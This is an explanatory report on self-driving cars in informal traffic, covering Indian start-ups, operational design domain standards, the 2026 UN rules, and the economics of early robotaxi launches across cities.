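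The company says it made thousands of test runs over tens of thousands of kilometres before the trial. Some were at a stone factory and on the university's campus. The trial should produce better evidence because the city's Department of Science and Technology will evaluate it. Ivanov (2026), in *Xe tự hành “Make in Việt Nam” bước vào phép thử lớn*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Hanoi requires measurable indicators and safety thresholds. He argues that the situations where the car has to stop or the supervisor has to step in matter as much as the distance covered. Son has promised to make the system's limits public. Publishing counts of stops and interventions, broken down by place and traffic, would be the most useful way to do that.

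### Swaayatt Robots in Bhopal

Indian start-ups have driven in more crowded places, with much less outside supervision. Sanjeev Sharma founded Swaayatt Robots in the central Indian city of Bhopal in 2015 and bought a Mahindra Bolero SUV to experiment on. Open's *Is India Ready for Driverless Cars?* describes a November 2017 video that Sharma filmed from the driver's seat with his hands off the wheel. The Bolero crept along a narrow residential lane with vehicles parked on both sides. When a motorbike came towards it fairly fast, the car haltingly steered a little to the left and let it pass.

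Later videos show harder situations. At a toll plaza at night, the car slowed for a speed bump and then chose a gate, with trucks zigzagging around it and others parked at random. Sharma told Analytics India Magazine that the car had shown "Level 5 capabilities". Level 5, the top of the SAE scale, means that software can drive wherever and whenever a human could. In January 2024, Analytics Vidhya repeated the claim in the headline *Indian Self-Driving Car Beats Tesla to Claim Level 5 Autonomy* (2024).

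A drive through one toll plaza can't establish Level 5. In EVreporter's *Swaayatt Robots developing autonomous driving tech in India*, Sharma himself said the company could handle almost every scenario "except for day time driving in city traffic". That exception covers much of what makes Indian driving hard, because daytime city traffic is where a car has to do most of its negotiating. Sharma said the company showed separate demonstrations because a complete drive from A to B would take far more money.

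The company has also filmed the car on busy streets. NDTV's *Swaayatt Robot CEO Reveals Success In Autonomous Driving On Indian Roads* describes a drive near a temple in Bhopal, in traffic that Sharma called suburban. The Core's *Self-Driving Cars* describes a six-minute video of the Bolero on a street without markings or pavements, where it gets past a cow, several pedestrians and two-wheelers that cut across its path. EVTechNews' *India’s Road to Autonomous Driving* puts the top speed of the company's self-driving SUVs at 50 km/h.

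Swaayatt's most distinctive demonstration is two-way traffic on a road wide enough for one vehicle. Suppose the road is 3.5 m wide and the self-driving car 1.75 m. An oncoming motorbike 0.73 m wide leaves about a metre to spare, or 34 cm between the vehicles and at each edge of the road if split evenly. An oncoming car 1.85 m wide doesn't fit, so one of the cars has to use the verge or wait at a wider spot. The software must judge early which vehicle will give way, because if they meet where they can't pass, one has to reverse. This is a game of Chicken in which both vehicles can stop, so the likely bad outcome is a standoff.

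Sharma's claim that other companies' cars "just come to a complete halt" in this situation is too sweeping. Parked cars leave a single lane for both directions on many London streets, and any company that drives there has to deal with oncoming traffic. But he was right that the problem is hard. Some of the self-play policies trained for Tartu ended in this kind of standoff.

According to *Self-Driving on Indian Roads*, which summarises a report by the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Swaayatt uses ordinary cameras to estimate the car's surroundings and how uncertain each part of the estimate is. Computer vision fills in lane markings where there are none. The company trains its driving software by reinforcement learning with several agents and uses game theory to model how road users respond to each other. It has also tried to rely less on detailed 3D maps, using sparse maps or satellite positioning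 instead.

Analytics India Magazine gives a few details of one of its planning systems. It combines five conventional agents, presumably decision-making programs with hand-written rules, with one trained by reinforcement learning. A method called pure pursuit then sets the steering. The car picks a point on its planned path a few metres ahead and steers along the arc that leads there:

δ = arctan(2Le / d²)

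As in the bicycle model, δ is the front-wheel angle and L is the wheelbase. The distance from the rear axle to the chosen point is d, and e is how far that point lies to one side. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a point 4 m away and half a metre to the left, the wheels turn by about 10°. If the point is 8 m away with the same sideways offset, they turn by 2.4°. A nearer point makes the car follow its path more closely but more jerkily.

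The planner runs more than 800 times a second on a single thread of an ordinary Intel processor, which suggests that it needs little computing power. Its speed is little evidence of good decisions, and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second supplies new information only about once every 27 cycles. A single setting controls how aggressively the car drives. This makes the planner easy to adapt to another city, but someone still has to decide how aggressive it may be there.

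It isn't always clear who was ready to take over in these videos. In early 2018 Sharma planned a highway run and said he would be in the driver's seat "just in case". Thawani's *Swaayatt Robots Technology Explanation* lists a video titled "Autonomous Dodging of Stochastic-Adversarial Traffic Without a Safety Driver", but the title doesn't establish whether anybody could stop the car. The videos are decent evidence that the car can get through some crowded places, but they don't show how many attempts it took. Swaayatt is small. It raised $3 million in 2021, and AutoTechInsight's *India-based autonomous driving startup Swaayatt Robots raises $4 million* reports a later round.

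### Minus Zero in Bangalore

Minus Zero, founded in Bangalore in 2021, also avoids lidar and detailed maps. Its prototype, zPod, feeds images from a ring of cameras into a single neural network that handles the whole driving task. The company first trained the network on millions of unlabelled video frames, then refined it with examples from expert human drivers, according to the Indian magazine Open. Unlabelled video is useful because nobody has to mark the objects in it. A network can learn how a scene usually develops by, for example, predicting what comes next and checking the prediction against the rest of the clip.

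Millions of frames may not amount to much driving. A million frames cover a little over nine hours at 30 frames a second, or longer if developers keep only a few frames from each second, as they often do. By comparison, the team behind Flow Pilot, an Indian driver-assistance project that works only on highways, told The Core that it had collected around 100,000 miles (160,000 km) of driving data.

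A single network could in principle respond to a rider's glance or shift of weight that a separate prediction program would discard. But it is harder to check, because it may not produce an explicit forecast that can be tested against a safety rule such as RSS. Cameras make the car cheaper, but the software has to infer distances that lidar would measure directly. In the earlier clearance budget, a 10 cm error in a motorbike's outline took up almost a fifth of the free space.

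Messe Frankfurt's *Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a video of the prototype in a Bangalore side street without markings, signals or pavements. Scooters overtake it on both sides and then cut in to turn, while vehicles from the other direction block the junction. The junction clears slowly and the car drives on. The person at the wheel touches the controls only in an emergency. Officials have allowed the prototype onto such streets since 2025. These streets are quiet by local standards, and one viewer called them some of the least busy in the city.

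This is probably the closest of these demonstrations to the left turn in Ho Chi Minh City, because the car had to get through a blocked junction. It also looks much better than the Tata Nano's run in 2017. An article in Open describes a busier test, in which zPod waited for a cow during rush hour on Bangalore's Outer Ring Road and then continued without braking suddenly. The article doesn't indicate that its writer was in the car.

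Minus Zero plans a first product that is more modest than its prototype. In this "Hands Off, Eyes On" system, the car steers, brakes and crosses junctions while the driver keeps watching. The company is also working with the truck maker Ashok Leyland on self-driving vehicles for ports, factories and company sites. Ritukar Vijay of the Indian firm Hi-Tech Robotic predicted in 2018 that self-driving vehicles in India would start in such places, which have fixed routes and few outsiders. Hanoi's choice of a technology park fits the same pattern.

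### Driver assistance on crowded streets

Far more people use driver assistance than ride in prototypes. In India, owners and testers of the MG Astor and the Mahindra XUV700, which use imported cameras and radar, report that lane keeping often switches off or corrects the steering too sharply where markings are faded, according to Open. These systems are built to follow painted lines, so the complaints don't show how newer software that plans its own path would behave.

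Chinese companies have gone further. By 2024, according to The Core, BYD and Huawei had introduced driver assistance designed for the country's dense cities. Tesla, which was then preparing to compete with them, released its own assistance for Chinese city streets in early 2025. The hardest places for such systems include "urban villages", former farming villages that a city has grown around. Their lanes are often too narrow for two cars to pass and full of scooters, deliveries and pedestrians. A car that gets through one with a driver supervising has navigated around people in a tight space, but this doesn't prove that it could do so without the driver.

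The driver can make a failure look like a success. If the car hesitates in front of a stream of scooters, a light press on the accelerator may get it moving, and a viewer who can't see the pedals won't know. If the driver brakes early, no one can tell whether the software would have stopped in time. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily, so a high intervention count can make a system look worse than it is.

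Companies can also choose which drives to publish, which makes their videos weaker evidence of how well a car drives. Suppose a car in a crowded street faces a conflict every five seconds and handles 96% of them without help. It would need its driver about once every two minutes, and without one it would soon block the street or hit someone. It would still complete a six-minute drive, with 72 conflicts, without help about one time in 19. A company that filmed 20 such drives could expect one video in which the driver never intervened.

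Other road users may respond to the driver as well. A rider who sees a person at the wheel may expect a human reaction, try to catch the driver's eye or worry that the driver isn't paying attention. If the seat is empty, the rider has only the car's movements to go by and may learn that it always brakes. So a supervised car whose driver never had to intervene could still be less able to hold its place in traffic once the driver is gone.

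### Local design or general models

Sharma has argued for local design since at least 2018, when he told Open that nobody could take foreign technology and "just slap it into a car" for Indian roads. He reasons that most developers start with orderly traffic and treat everything else as an exception. In India, vehicles on the wrong side of the road, drivers who play chicken and animals in the way are common, so a system has to expect them from the start. A short drive in Bangalore also contains more unusual situations than many kilometres of German motorway. On this view, local companies learn more from each kilometre and can manage with cheaper equipment.

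Many of these firms also plan to export their systems. Son says that a system that runs stably in Hanoi's traffic can run in any large city in the world, and Open similarly claims that Minus Zero's car could use what it learns in Bangalore to drive in Jakarta or Johannesburg. The recorded-traffic experiments are evidence against the claim that such systems will work anywhere, because a model trained only on Taiwan's scooter-heavy traffic predicted American traffic very badly. Cars trained on chaotic streets also get little practice at motorway speeds. Messe Frankfurt concedes that a model trained in India will need fine-tuning for other countries.

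The rival view is that most of driving is the same everywhere. Cars in Hanoi and Phoenix both have to recognise people, judge distances and predict movement, and a large model trained on many cities should learn these skills better than a small one trained on one. Local recordings would then cover what differs, such as how close riders come and how drivers show that they mean to go. Companies with large fleets can also afford far more data and computing than Swaayatt or Minus Zero, whose seed round was $1.7 million. Wayve's need for local recordings in unfamiliar traffic is consistent with this view.

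Browning (2026) describes the commercial version of this view in *Nuro’s bet on becoming the “Android” for autonomous vehicles*. Nuro, a Californian company that began with its own delivery vehicles, now licenses its driving system and expects a few suppliers to serve most of the industry. Minus Zero's chief executive, Gagandeep Reehal, has also compared his company's ambition to Android, and Sharma expects only four or five self-driving technology companies to remain worldwide by 2030. Both camps therefore expect a handful of systems to drive nearly everywhere, but they disagree about where such a system should learn first.

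Local companies also disagree about how to design for chaotic traffic. Phenikaa-X relies on detailed maps and lidar, while Minus Zero uses neither. Minus Zero's single learned network is closer in design to Wayve's than to Swaayatt's planner, which has five conventional agents.

The disagreement is therefore about whether skill in informal traffic comes mainly from data or from design. If it comes from data, a large company can record a few thousand hours of driving in Hanoi and catch up. If it depends on design choices, such as planning jointly with riders instead of following a lane, a model built around lanes could keep failing however much local data it receives. The transfer experiments support the data explanation, since modest local training often removed much of the error. But none of them tested a large general model in dense motorbike traffic that could respond to it, so they leave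 the local firms' case unsettled in the conditions most important to it.

### A fixed route at rush hour

A fairly simple road test would narrow the disagreement. A local company's car and a general developer's car would each drive the same 5 km through central Hanoi at the morning peak, with a safety driver. At 2 m/s, a run would take about 42 minutes. The organisers would choose the route and publish every run. They would also keep a second route secret until the end, so a car couldn't succeed just by learning particular junctions.

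The organisers would need to count interventions that prevented a collision separately from those that got a stuck car moving. They would also need to time each run against a taxi on the same route, because a developer could otherwise lower its intervention count by making the car wait, as Ding and colleagues pointed out about their own lane changes.

Suppose the local car needs 10 interventions in 100 runs and the general one needs 20. If the two were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With 200 runs each and the same intervention rates, that would fall to less than one time in fifty. A few months of driving could therefore be enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

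The trend would matter as much as the total. If the general car began badly but matched the local car after a few weeks of local recordings, it had mostly lacked data. If it stopped improving while still well behind the local car, the local firms would have good evidence that design matters. Sending the local car to a similar route in Chennai or London would test the claim that it can drive anywhere.

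Even the better result in this example, ten interventions in 100 runs, would be far from good enough for a driverless car. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each making 15 such trips a day, would need 1,500 interventions daily, and many of them would be needed too suddenly for a remote agent to respond.

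## Standards and permits: how operating limits describe traffic

Before a company can run cars without a driver, it has to state the conditions in which they can drive safely, called the operational design domain. Regulators can then base a permit on those conditions. The published standards give companies detailed terms for describing roads and weather, but very few for how people behave in traffic.

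### What the standards list

The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery covers things that don't move, such as lanes, junctions and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include rain, dust, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the self-driving car itself.

Much of this comes from a British specification, PAS 1883. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) describes every attribute. The British standards body has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the ISO standard (BSI, *Operational design domain*, 2025). The original list has gaps in its coverage of informal traffic.

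| Feature of informal traffic | Closest attributes in PAS 1883 | What a developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Lane discipline | Width, marking, type and number of lanes | Whether drivers keep to the lanes |
| Informal right of way | Road signs and type of junction | Who gives way in practice, and how they show it |
| Street trade | Shared space, street furniture, temporary structures | Stalls that spread into the road, and customers who stop there |
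| Animals | Animals, as one type of road user | Which animals, and whether anyone is leading them |

The list is also much more exact about weather than about crowds. Khastgir suggests 13 grades of wind and five of rain, but no unit or scale for traffic density. One sample definition, from an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, caps wind at 15 m/s and rain at 10 mm/h, and marks every lane attribute "not applicable". It allows vulnerable road users and animals without limiting their number. The format can therefore describe a place without lanes, but the developer has to choose a measure to specify how crowded it may get. DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), from the French transport ministry, reports that some approaches don't treat traffic density as part of the ODD at all.

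If a definition names only a broad category, Khastgir's rules require the car to handle everything listed under it, which may be more than the developer intended. A company that allows "traffic" without giving further detail has committed its car to handling animals, parked vehicles and any traffic density.

ISO leaves the behaviour of other road users to test scenarios, which combine a set of operating conditions with what people do in them. This works well for testing, because developers can try many kinds of behaviour on the same street. It is less suitable for permits, because a junction in Da Nang and one in Ho Chi Minh City could have identical operational design domains (ODDs) despite their different customs at red lights.

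Experts know about this gap. In April 2026 WMG, the University of Warwick department where Khastgir worked on the British list, proposed a correction to draft UN guidance because an ODD includes no definition of traffic behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the proposal. Developers may add their own attributes, and BSI's *Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications* offers a separate vocabulary for what other road users do. But ISO wants objective boundaries, so instead of "orderly traffic" a developer would have to write something like "no more than one rider in five travels against the flow".

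### A market street, attribute by attribute

Suppose a developer wants its car to drive along a 300 m market street during trading hours. The street is 5 m wide between the stalls. The limits below are invented, but most of the attributes come from PAS 1883.

| Attribute | Limit | In PAS 1883? | Can the car measure it as it drives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | This street only | Yes | Yes, from positioning and a map |
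| Road type | Shared space without lanes or kerbs | Yes | Yes, from the map and cameras |
| Surface | Asphalt, wet or dry, not flooded | Yes | Partly, since the depth of a puddle is hard to judge |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h | Yes | Roughly |
| Light | Daytime, including shade under awnings | Yes | Yes |
| Ego vehicle's speed | Up to 2 m/s | Yes | Yes |
| Types of road user | Pedestrians, two-wheelers, handcarts, dogs | In broad terms | Mostly |
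| Density | Up to one road user per 4 m² | Yes, without a unit | Partly, since people hide one another |
| Free width | At least 3 m | Only as lane width | Yes, as far ahead as it can see |
| Lane discipline | Up to 20% of riders going against the flow | No | Yes, after watching for a minute or so |
| Street trade | Stalls up to 0.5 m over their line; sellers may step out | No | The stalls, but not what the sellers intend |
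| Right of way | Someone lets the car go within 20 s, on average | No | Only after it has waited |

The car can easily measure its position and speed, but these will rarely determine whether it gets through. Density matters more and is harder to measure. The limit is 25 road users in the 100 m² stretch from 10 m behind the car to 10 m ahead. If a third of them are hidden, the car counts about 17 when 25 are present. It could treat a count of 17 as the limit, but the hidden share probably grows as the street fills.

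Khastgir's specification requires an automated car to monitor the attributes of its operational design domain (ODD) while it drives. During a trial, a safety operator or dispatcher may do this instead. The specification also mentions sensors outside the car that send it attribute values. Before the car turned into a market, for example, a camera on a pole there could count many of the people the car couldn't see.

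The limits also interact. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents an operational domain as every combination of its attributes' values. Twelve attributes with three levels each would give 531,441 combinations. A plain table like this one allows the heaviest rain, the densest crowd and the narrowest gap all at once, a combination the developer may never have tested. Khastgir points out that written rules can capture such dependencies better, for example by lowering the top speed when it rains. The market definition needs a similar rule that lowers the top speed as the crowd thickens.

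### When the crowd thickens around the car

ISO expects an automated car to perform a fallback manoeuvre when it leaves its ODD. On the market street, a stationary car can leave its ODD if the crowd around it grows.

Suppose the car is halfway along the street with 15 road users in the 100 m² around it, and every four seconds one more arrives than leaves. The car reaches its limit of 25 after 40 seconds. Driving the 150 m to the nearest end of the street takes 75 seconds even at 2 m/s, and in that time the number of road users around the car would rise by about 19. To get out before reaching the limit, the car would have to start leaving when there were only six around it, so a developer that took the density limit literally could hardly use the street.

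The usual fallback is to stop in a minimal risk condition. A car 1.85 m wide that stops in the middle of the street leaves about 1.6 m on each side, enough for motorbikes and handcarts to pass but not another car. Pulling over to within 15 cm of the stalls would leave 3 m on the other side. However, a car with the turning circle of the electric saloon described earlier needs about 5 m of clear road ahead to move over that far, which it won't have in a crowd. Once stopped, it may not be able to set off again under RSS with people standing so close.

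A stop that is safe for the passengers can therefore trap everyone behind the car, including an ambulance. Khastgir's specification offers a better option, switching to a degraded mode. When density exceeds one road user per 4 m², for instance, the car could slow to 0.5 m/s instead of stopping. But the developer would have to show that the car can drive in the densest crowds that occur on the street, and there is still little published evidence for that.

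Another approach is to plan the stopping places first. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) bases the operating domain of remotely driven vehicles on whether they can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Under this principle, the car could enter the market only if it could always reach a place to stop without blocking the street. The city could keep a bay clear every 50 m, though stallholders would probably resent losing the space.

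### Motorway jams as an early Level 3 domain

Motorway traffic jams were among the first conditions in which regulators let drivers look away from the road. The design of a motorway removes most of the need to negotiate with other road users.

| Rule or system | Speed | Main conditions | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021 | Up to 60 km/h at first, up to 130 km/h since 2023 | No pedestrians or cyclists; a physical barrier between the two directions | In force |
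| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot, Japan, 2021 | Starts below 30 km/h, ends above 50 km/h | Congested expressways | Honda leased 100 cars and no longer makes the model |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, Germany, 2022 | Up to 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | Suitable motorways and weather | Dropped in January 2026 |

Mercedes-Benz's retreat is weak evidence about the difficulty of traffic jams, since a company can drop a product because it costs too much or sells badly. The rules are more informative. Regulation 157 requires a gap of at least 2 m to the vehicle in front, even at a standstill, whereas the median car in the Chennai jam stopped 1.32 m behind the next vehicle.

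Even a motorway jam can be hard to classify by its road users. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024), which uses Regulation 157 as an example, has only three categories: all types, automated vehicles only, and mixed traffic without vulnerable road users. Motorways exclude pedestrians and cyclists, but motorcyclists, whom the taxonomy counts as vulnerable, may still ride between the queues of cars.

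Leaving the operating domain is also much easier on a motorway. A traffic-jam system usually reaches its limit because the jam clears and traffic speeds up, so the car alerts its driver to take over with open road ahead. On the market street, a robotaxi reaches its limit as it runs out of space, and there may be nobody on board who can drive.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.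 The other text, a global technical regulation, takes effect only through each country's own rule-making (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring after launch than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Manufacturers can therefore argue for operating on an unusual street, but much depends on the judgement of the authority that assesses them.

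An automated car must not unreasonably disrupt traffic, a requirement that applies to both creeping and waiting. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance that would still allow normal interactions that make other drivers adjust their speed, such as joining from a slip road or waiting at a turn without its own signal. A car would therefore not automatically break the rule by edging into a junction and making riders slow down, or by waiting for a gap. A ten-minute wait is harder to defend, and assessors would have to decide where normal waiting ends.

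The rules also require the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard with regard to "national specificities". This matters for left turns in Ho Chi Minh City, where even careful drivers don't wait for a clear gap. The guidance could let a manufacturer compare its car with local drivers, though a regulator might reasonably reject that comparison if local drivers crash often.

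The European Commission proposed that tests involving other road users should show a broad range of the real behaviour relevant to the ODD. Under that wording, tests among drivers who keep to their lanes would do little to support a permit application for Hanoi.

Whether animals count as road users is less settled. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including them in the definition of "other road user". Experts replied that the draft already describes animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal further. For a developer in India, the list of behaviours probably matters more than the definition, because its cars have to get past cows whether or not the definition includes animals.

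The working group postponed several subjects, including remote assistance, signals from the car to people outside it, and a common vocabulary for ODDs. All three matter in informal traffic. Without a common vocabulary, two manufacturers could describe the same crowded street in ways that a regulator can't easily compare. The guidance is unfinished, and the UN forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

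### Night hours in Gangnam

Permits often limit the crowding a car encounters indirectly, by restricting its routes and hours. Hanoi's trial, for example, keeps to fixed routes and excludes most commuting hours. A limit on hours is easy to enforce because the car only needs a clock, but it is a crude substitute for a limit on density. A football match or a night market can fill a street at an hour when it is usually empty.

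Seoul seems to be a clear example of this approach. In September 2024 the city started a robotaxi service in Gangnam, one of its busiest districts, with a safety driver on board. The cars ran on weekdays from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m., when traffic is much lighter than during the day.

The city, however, presented the service as a way to provide more rides late at night, when many people in Gangnam want a taxi, and did not cite traffic density. That demand would be a good reason to choose those hours even if the cars could handle the evening rush. Light traffic probably made the service easier to approve, but the hours alone don't show that the cars would have failed in daytime traffic.

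The limits on where the software could drive are more revealing. It drove on the main roads, but the city had the safety driver take over in narrow alleys, residential streets and school zones, where a car has to pass close to people. This applied even in the middle of the night.

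## Which cities got robotaxis first, and why

The night robotaxi service in Seoul's Gangnam district began four years after people in Phoenix could take a driverless taxi, even though Seoul is a rich city where most drivers obey the rules. The usual explanations for such differences are how easy the traffic is, what governments permit, where the developers are based and how much taxi drivers earn.

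### Fifteen cities

The table shows an early robotaxi service in each city or, where there was none, a trial. Most travel times are 2025 figures from the Dutch maps company TomTom, published in *The global traffic challenge in numbers* (2026) and on the city pages of its *Traffic overview*. The Phoenix figure is from 2024 and was reported by Axios (2025), and Dubai's is based on Khaleej Times' *Dubai motorists lose nearly 4 days to traffic in 2025* (2026). For Singapore and Hanoi, the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) gives only their 2024 rank among 25 Southeast Asian cities, where first is the most congested.

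| City | Date | Operator | Paid rides? | Safety driver? | Area and hours at that date | Minutes to drive 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | August 2016 | nuTonomy | No | Yes | One business district, invited riders | Ranked 19th of 25 |
| Phoenix | October 2020 | Waymo | Yes | No | About 130 km² of suburbs, all hours | 11 |
| Beijing | November 2021 | Apollo Go, Pony.ai | Yes | Yes | 60 km² around Yizhuang | – |
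| Guangzhou | May 2022 | Pony.ai | Yes | Yes | Nansha district, 8:30 to 22:30 | – |
| San Francisco | June 2022 | Cruise | Yes | No | Part of the city, 22:00 to 6:00 | 30 |
| Wuhan | August 2022 | Apollo Go | Yes | No | 13 km² of a development zone, 9:00 to 17:00 | – |
| Los Angeles | April 2024 | Waymo | Yes | No | About 160 km², all hours | 16 |
| Abu Dhabi | November 2025 | WeRide, through Uber | Yes | No | Yas Island | 22 |
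| Dubai | December 2025 | WeRide, through Uber | Yes | Yes | Two coastal districts | 19 |
| New York | Until March 2026 | Waymo | No | Yes | Eight test cars | Not among the 30 slowest |
| Hong Kong | June 2026 | Apollo Go and others | Trial | Backup operator required | Parts of Lantau (Apollo Go) | 25 |
| London | July 2026 | Apollo Go | No | Yes | Tests in Brent | 36 |
| Hanoi | August 2026 | Phenikaa-X | No | Yes | 11.5 km route, 9:00 to 16:30 | Ranked 6th of 25 |
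| Las Vegas | December 2026 | Motional, through Uber | Yes | No | – | – |
| Bengaluru (Bangalore) | No service | – | – | – | – | 36 |

### Ease of traffic

Easy driving only partly explains which cities got robotaxis first. It fits Phoenix, where Waymo's first driverless area included part of the suburb of Mesa. TomTom finds that drivers in Mesa cover 17.1 km in 15 minutes, four times as far as in Bengaluru. But San Francisco had paid driverless rides before Los Angeles, Abu Dhabi or Dubai, although its traffic is slower than theirs. Driving a kilometre takes the same time in London as in Bengaluru, to within a second, yet Waymo, Wayve and Apollo Go are all testing in London.

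Congestion figures are also a poor guide to informal traffic. TomTom's congestion level measures how much longer a trip takes than it would on free-flowing roads. In 2025 it was 59.8% in Los Angeles and 58.6% in Chennai, according to Deccan Herald, although the two cities are very different to drive in. Road deaths may be a better guide, though death rates also depend on speed, helmets and hospitals. Dubai had 1.8 deaths per 100,000 people in 2024, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Shorter trips, safer streets*. India had more than 177,000 deaths that year, according to government figures cited by Autocar India, or about 12 per 100,000.

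Wuhan, Beijing and Guangzhou are crowded cities that opened early, but the companies began in the easier parts of each. Yizhuang in Beijing and the Wuhan zone are planned business districts with wide roads, and Nansha is a port district some 50 km from central Guangzhou. The three cities are therefore weaker evidence against the traffic explanation than a comparison of whole cities would suggest.

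The table includes two cities with informal traffic, Hanoi and Bengaluru, and neither has a paid robotaxi service. The traffic explanation predicts this, but both cities also have low wages and restrictive rules.

### Permission

Permission is the easiest explanation to test, because governments sometimes change the rules while the traffic stays the same. In April 2026, after the Wuhan stoppage, China stopped issuing new Level 4 licences for about three months, regardless of how well the cars could drive. Three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis or trials, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that authorities finished a review of the industry in late June and then began issuing licences again in some cities.

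New York State requires a human operator behind the wheel of a self-driving car, as Vital City's *Where's Waymo?* explains. Nobody had shown that the cars couldn't handle the traffic, but the state dropped a plan to legalise robotaxis after taxi unions and transit workers opposed it, according to Krishna, who writes for a newsletter from the Indian stockbroker Zerodha.

Permission alone isn't enough to bring robotaxis to a city. Texas has allowed driverless cars on its roads since 2017, but Waymo didn't open to the public in Austin until 2025. Permission also depends partly on the other factors, since officials can more easily approve a service on quiet, wide roads or one that a local company wants to run.

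### Home base

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the early paid services were in those two countries. Within each country, a developer's home city is a weaker guide to where it launched first. Waymo is based near San Francisco but opened first in Phoenix. Hyundai-owned Motional is based in Boston, but Massachusetts requires a human operator, and the company started its driverless service with Uber in Las Vegas instead (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*).

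Wayve is based in London, but the city has no public robotaxi service. Apollo Go and its partner Lyft hope to start one there in 2027, if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). Abu Dhabi and Dubai had no comparable local developer and brought in WeRide from China.

Singapore is harder to explain, because it has orderly traffic, high wages and a government that wanted the technology, yet Phoenix, San Francisco and Wuhan all had paid driverless rides first. Singapore had hosted the first public robotaxi trial in 2016, run by nuTonomy, an American start-up that later became part of Motional. In Hong Kong, which is also rich and orderly, the government had issued seven pilot licences for 63 vehicles by June 2026, according to *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests* (Lam, 2026).

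The table has too few cities to establish why some got robotaxis first. It gives travel times for eight cities, five of which have had paid robotaxi rides, including the four with the fastest traffic. If traffic made no difference, there would be a 1 in 14 chance of this pattern. The four fastest cities are also rich and sunny, their governments allow the cars, and Waymo and WeRide account for two each. Government permission seems to best explain when individual launches happened, while ease of traffic may matter more in choosing where in a city to begin.

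### A driver's pay in San Francisco and Bengaluru

Robotaxis save the most money where drivers are well paid. That could explain why San Francisco got them early, but not why Wuhan got them before London. The cost of the cars also matters.

Pony.ai said in November 2025 that its newest robotaxis had broken even in Guangzhou. Each took in about 299 yuan ($42) a day from 23 orders, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), so each must have cost about $15,000 a year to run. Such calculations normally include the vehicle, its sensors and support staff but leave out research and head office. A driver working 12 hours a day at 25 yuan an hour would cost as much as the robotaxi, so the cars can make financial sense in China even if wages aren't high.

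Suppose an ordinary electric taxi costs $5,000 a year to own and run. Automation then adds about $10,000. Suppose also that a driver in Bengaluru earns 100 rupees ($1.10) an hour after expenses, or 25,000 rupees in a 250-hour month. San Francisco's minimum wage was $19.18 an hour from July 2025.

| One car, 12 hours a day, every day | San Francisco | Bengaluru |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' pay saved per year | $84,000 | $4,900 |
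| Cost of automation at Guangzhou prices | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Gain or loss from automating | $74,000 gain | $5,100 loss |

An operator in San Francisco could spend eight times as much on automation as one in Guangzhou and still break even, though costs in San Francisco are surely higher. For an operator in Bengaluru to break even, either the cost of automation would have to halve or drivers' pay would have to double. At 7% growth a year, pay would double in about ten years, but hardware prices could fall faster than that. Low wages would therefore delay robotaxis in India but not block them permanently.

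### Fewer trips in slow traffic

The example leaves out speed, which limits how many fares a car can collect. Suppose that on each trip a car drives 2 km empty to reach the passenger, drives 5 km with the passenger aboard and spends five minutes on stops. The resulting figures are upper limits because they assume another passenger is always waiting.

| Traffic | Time to drive 7 km | Trips in 12 hours | Income needed per trip to cover $42 a day |
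|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2024 average | 8 min | 57 | $0.73 |
| San Francisco, 2025 average | 21 min | 28 | $1.51 |
| Bengaluru, 2025 average | 25 min | 24 | $1.77 |
| Bengaluru, 2025 evening rush | 32 min | 20 | $2.15 |
| Chennai jam, 2 m/s | 58 min | 11 | $3.69 |

The evening figure uses the 45 minutes per 10 km that NDTV gives for Bengaluru. Even at the city's average speed, the robotaxi would need about 160 rupees per trip. The official auto-rickshaw fare for the same ride is 90 rupees, based on the August 2025 rates of 36 rupees for the first 2 km and 18 rupees for each kilometre after that. A robotaxi that lost another five minutes per trip by giving way too readily would make 20 trips a day instead of 24, costing its operator a sixth of its revenue.

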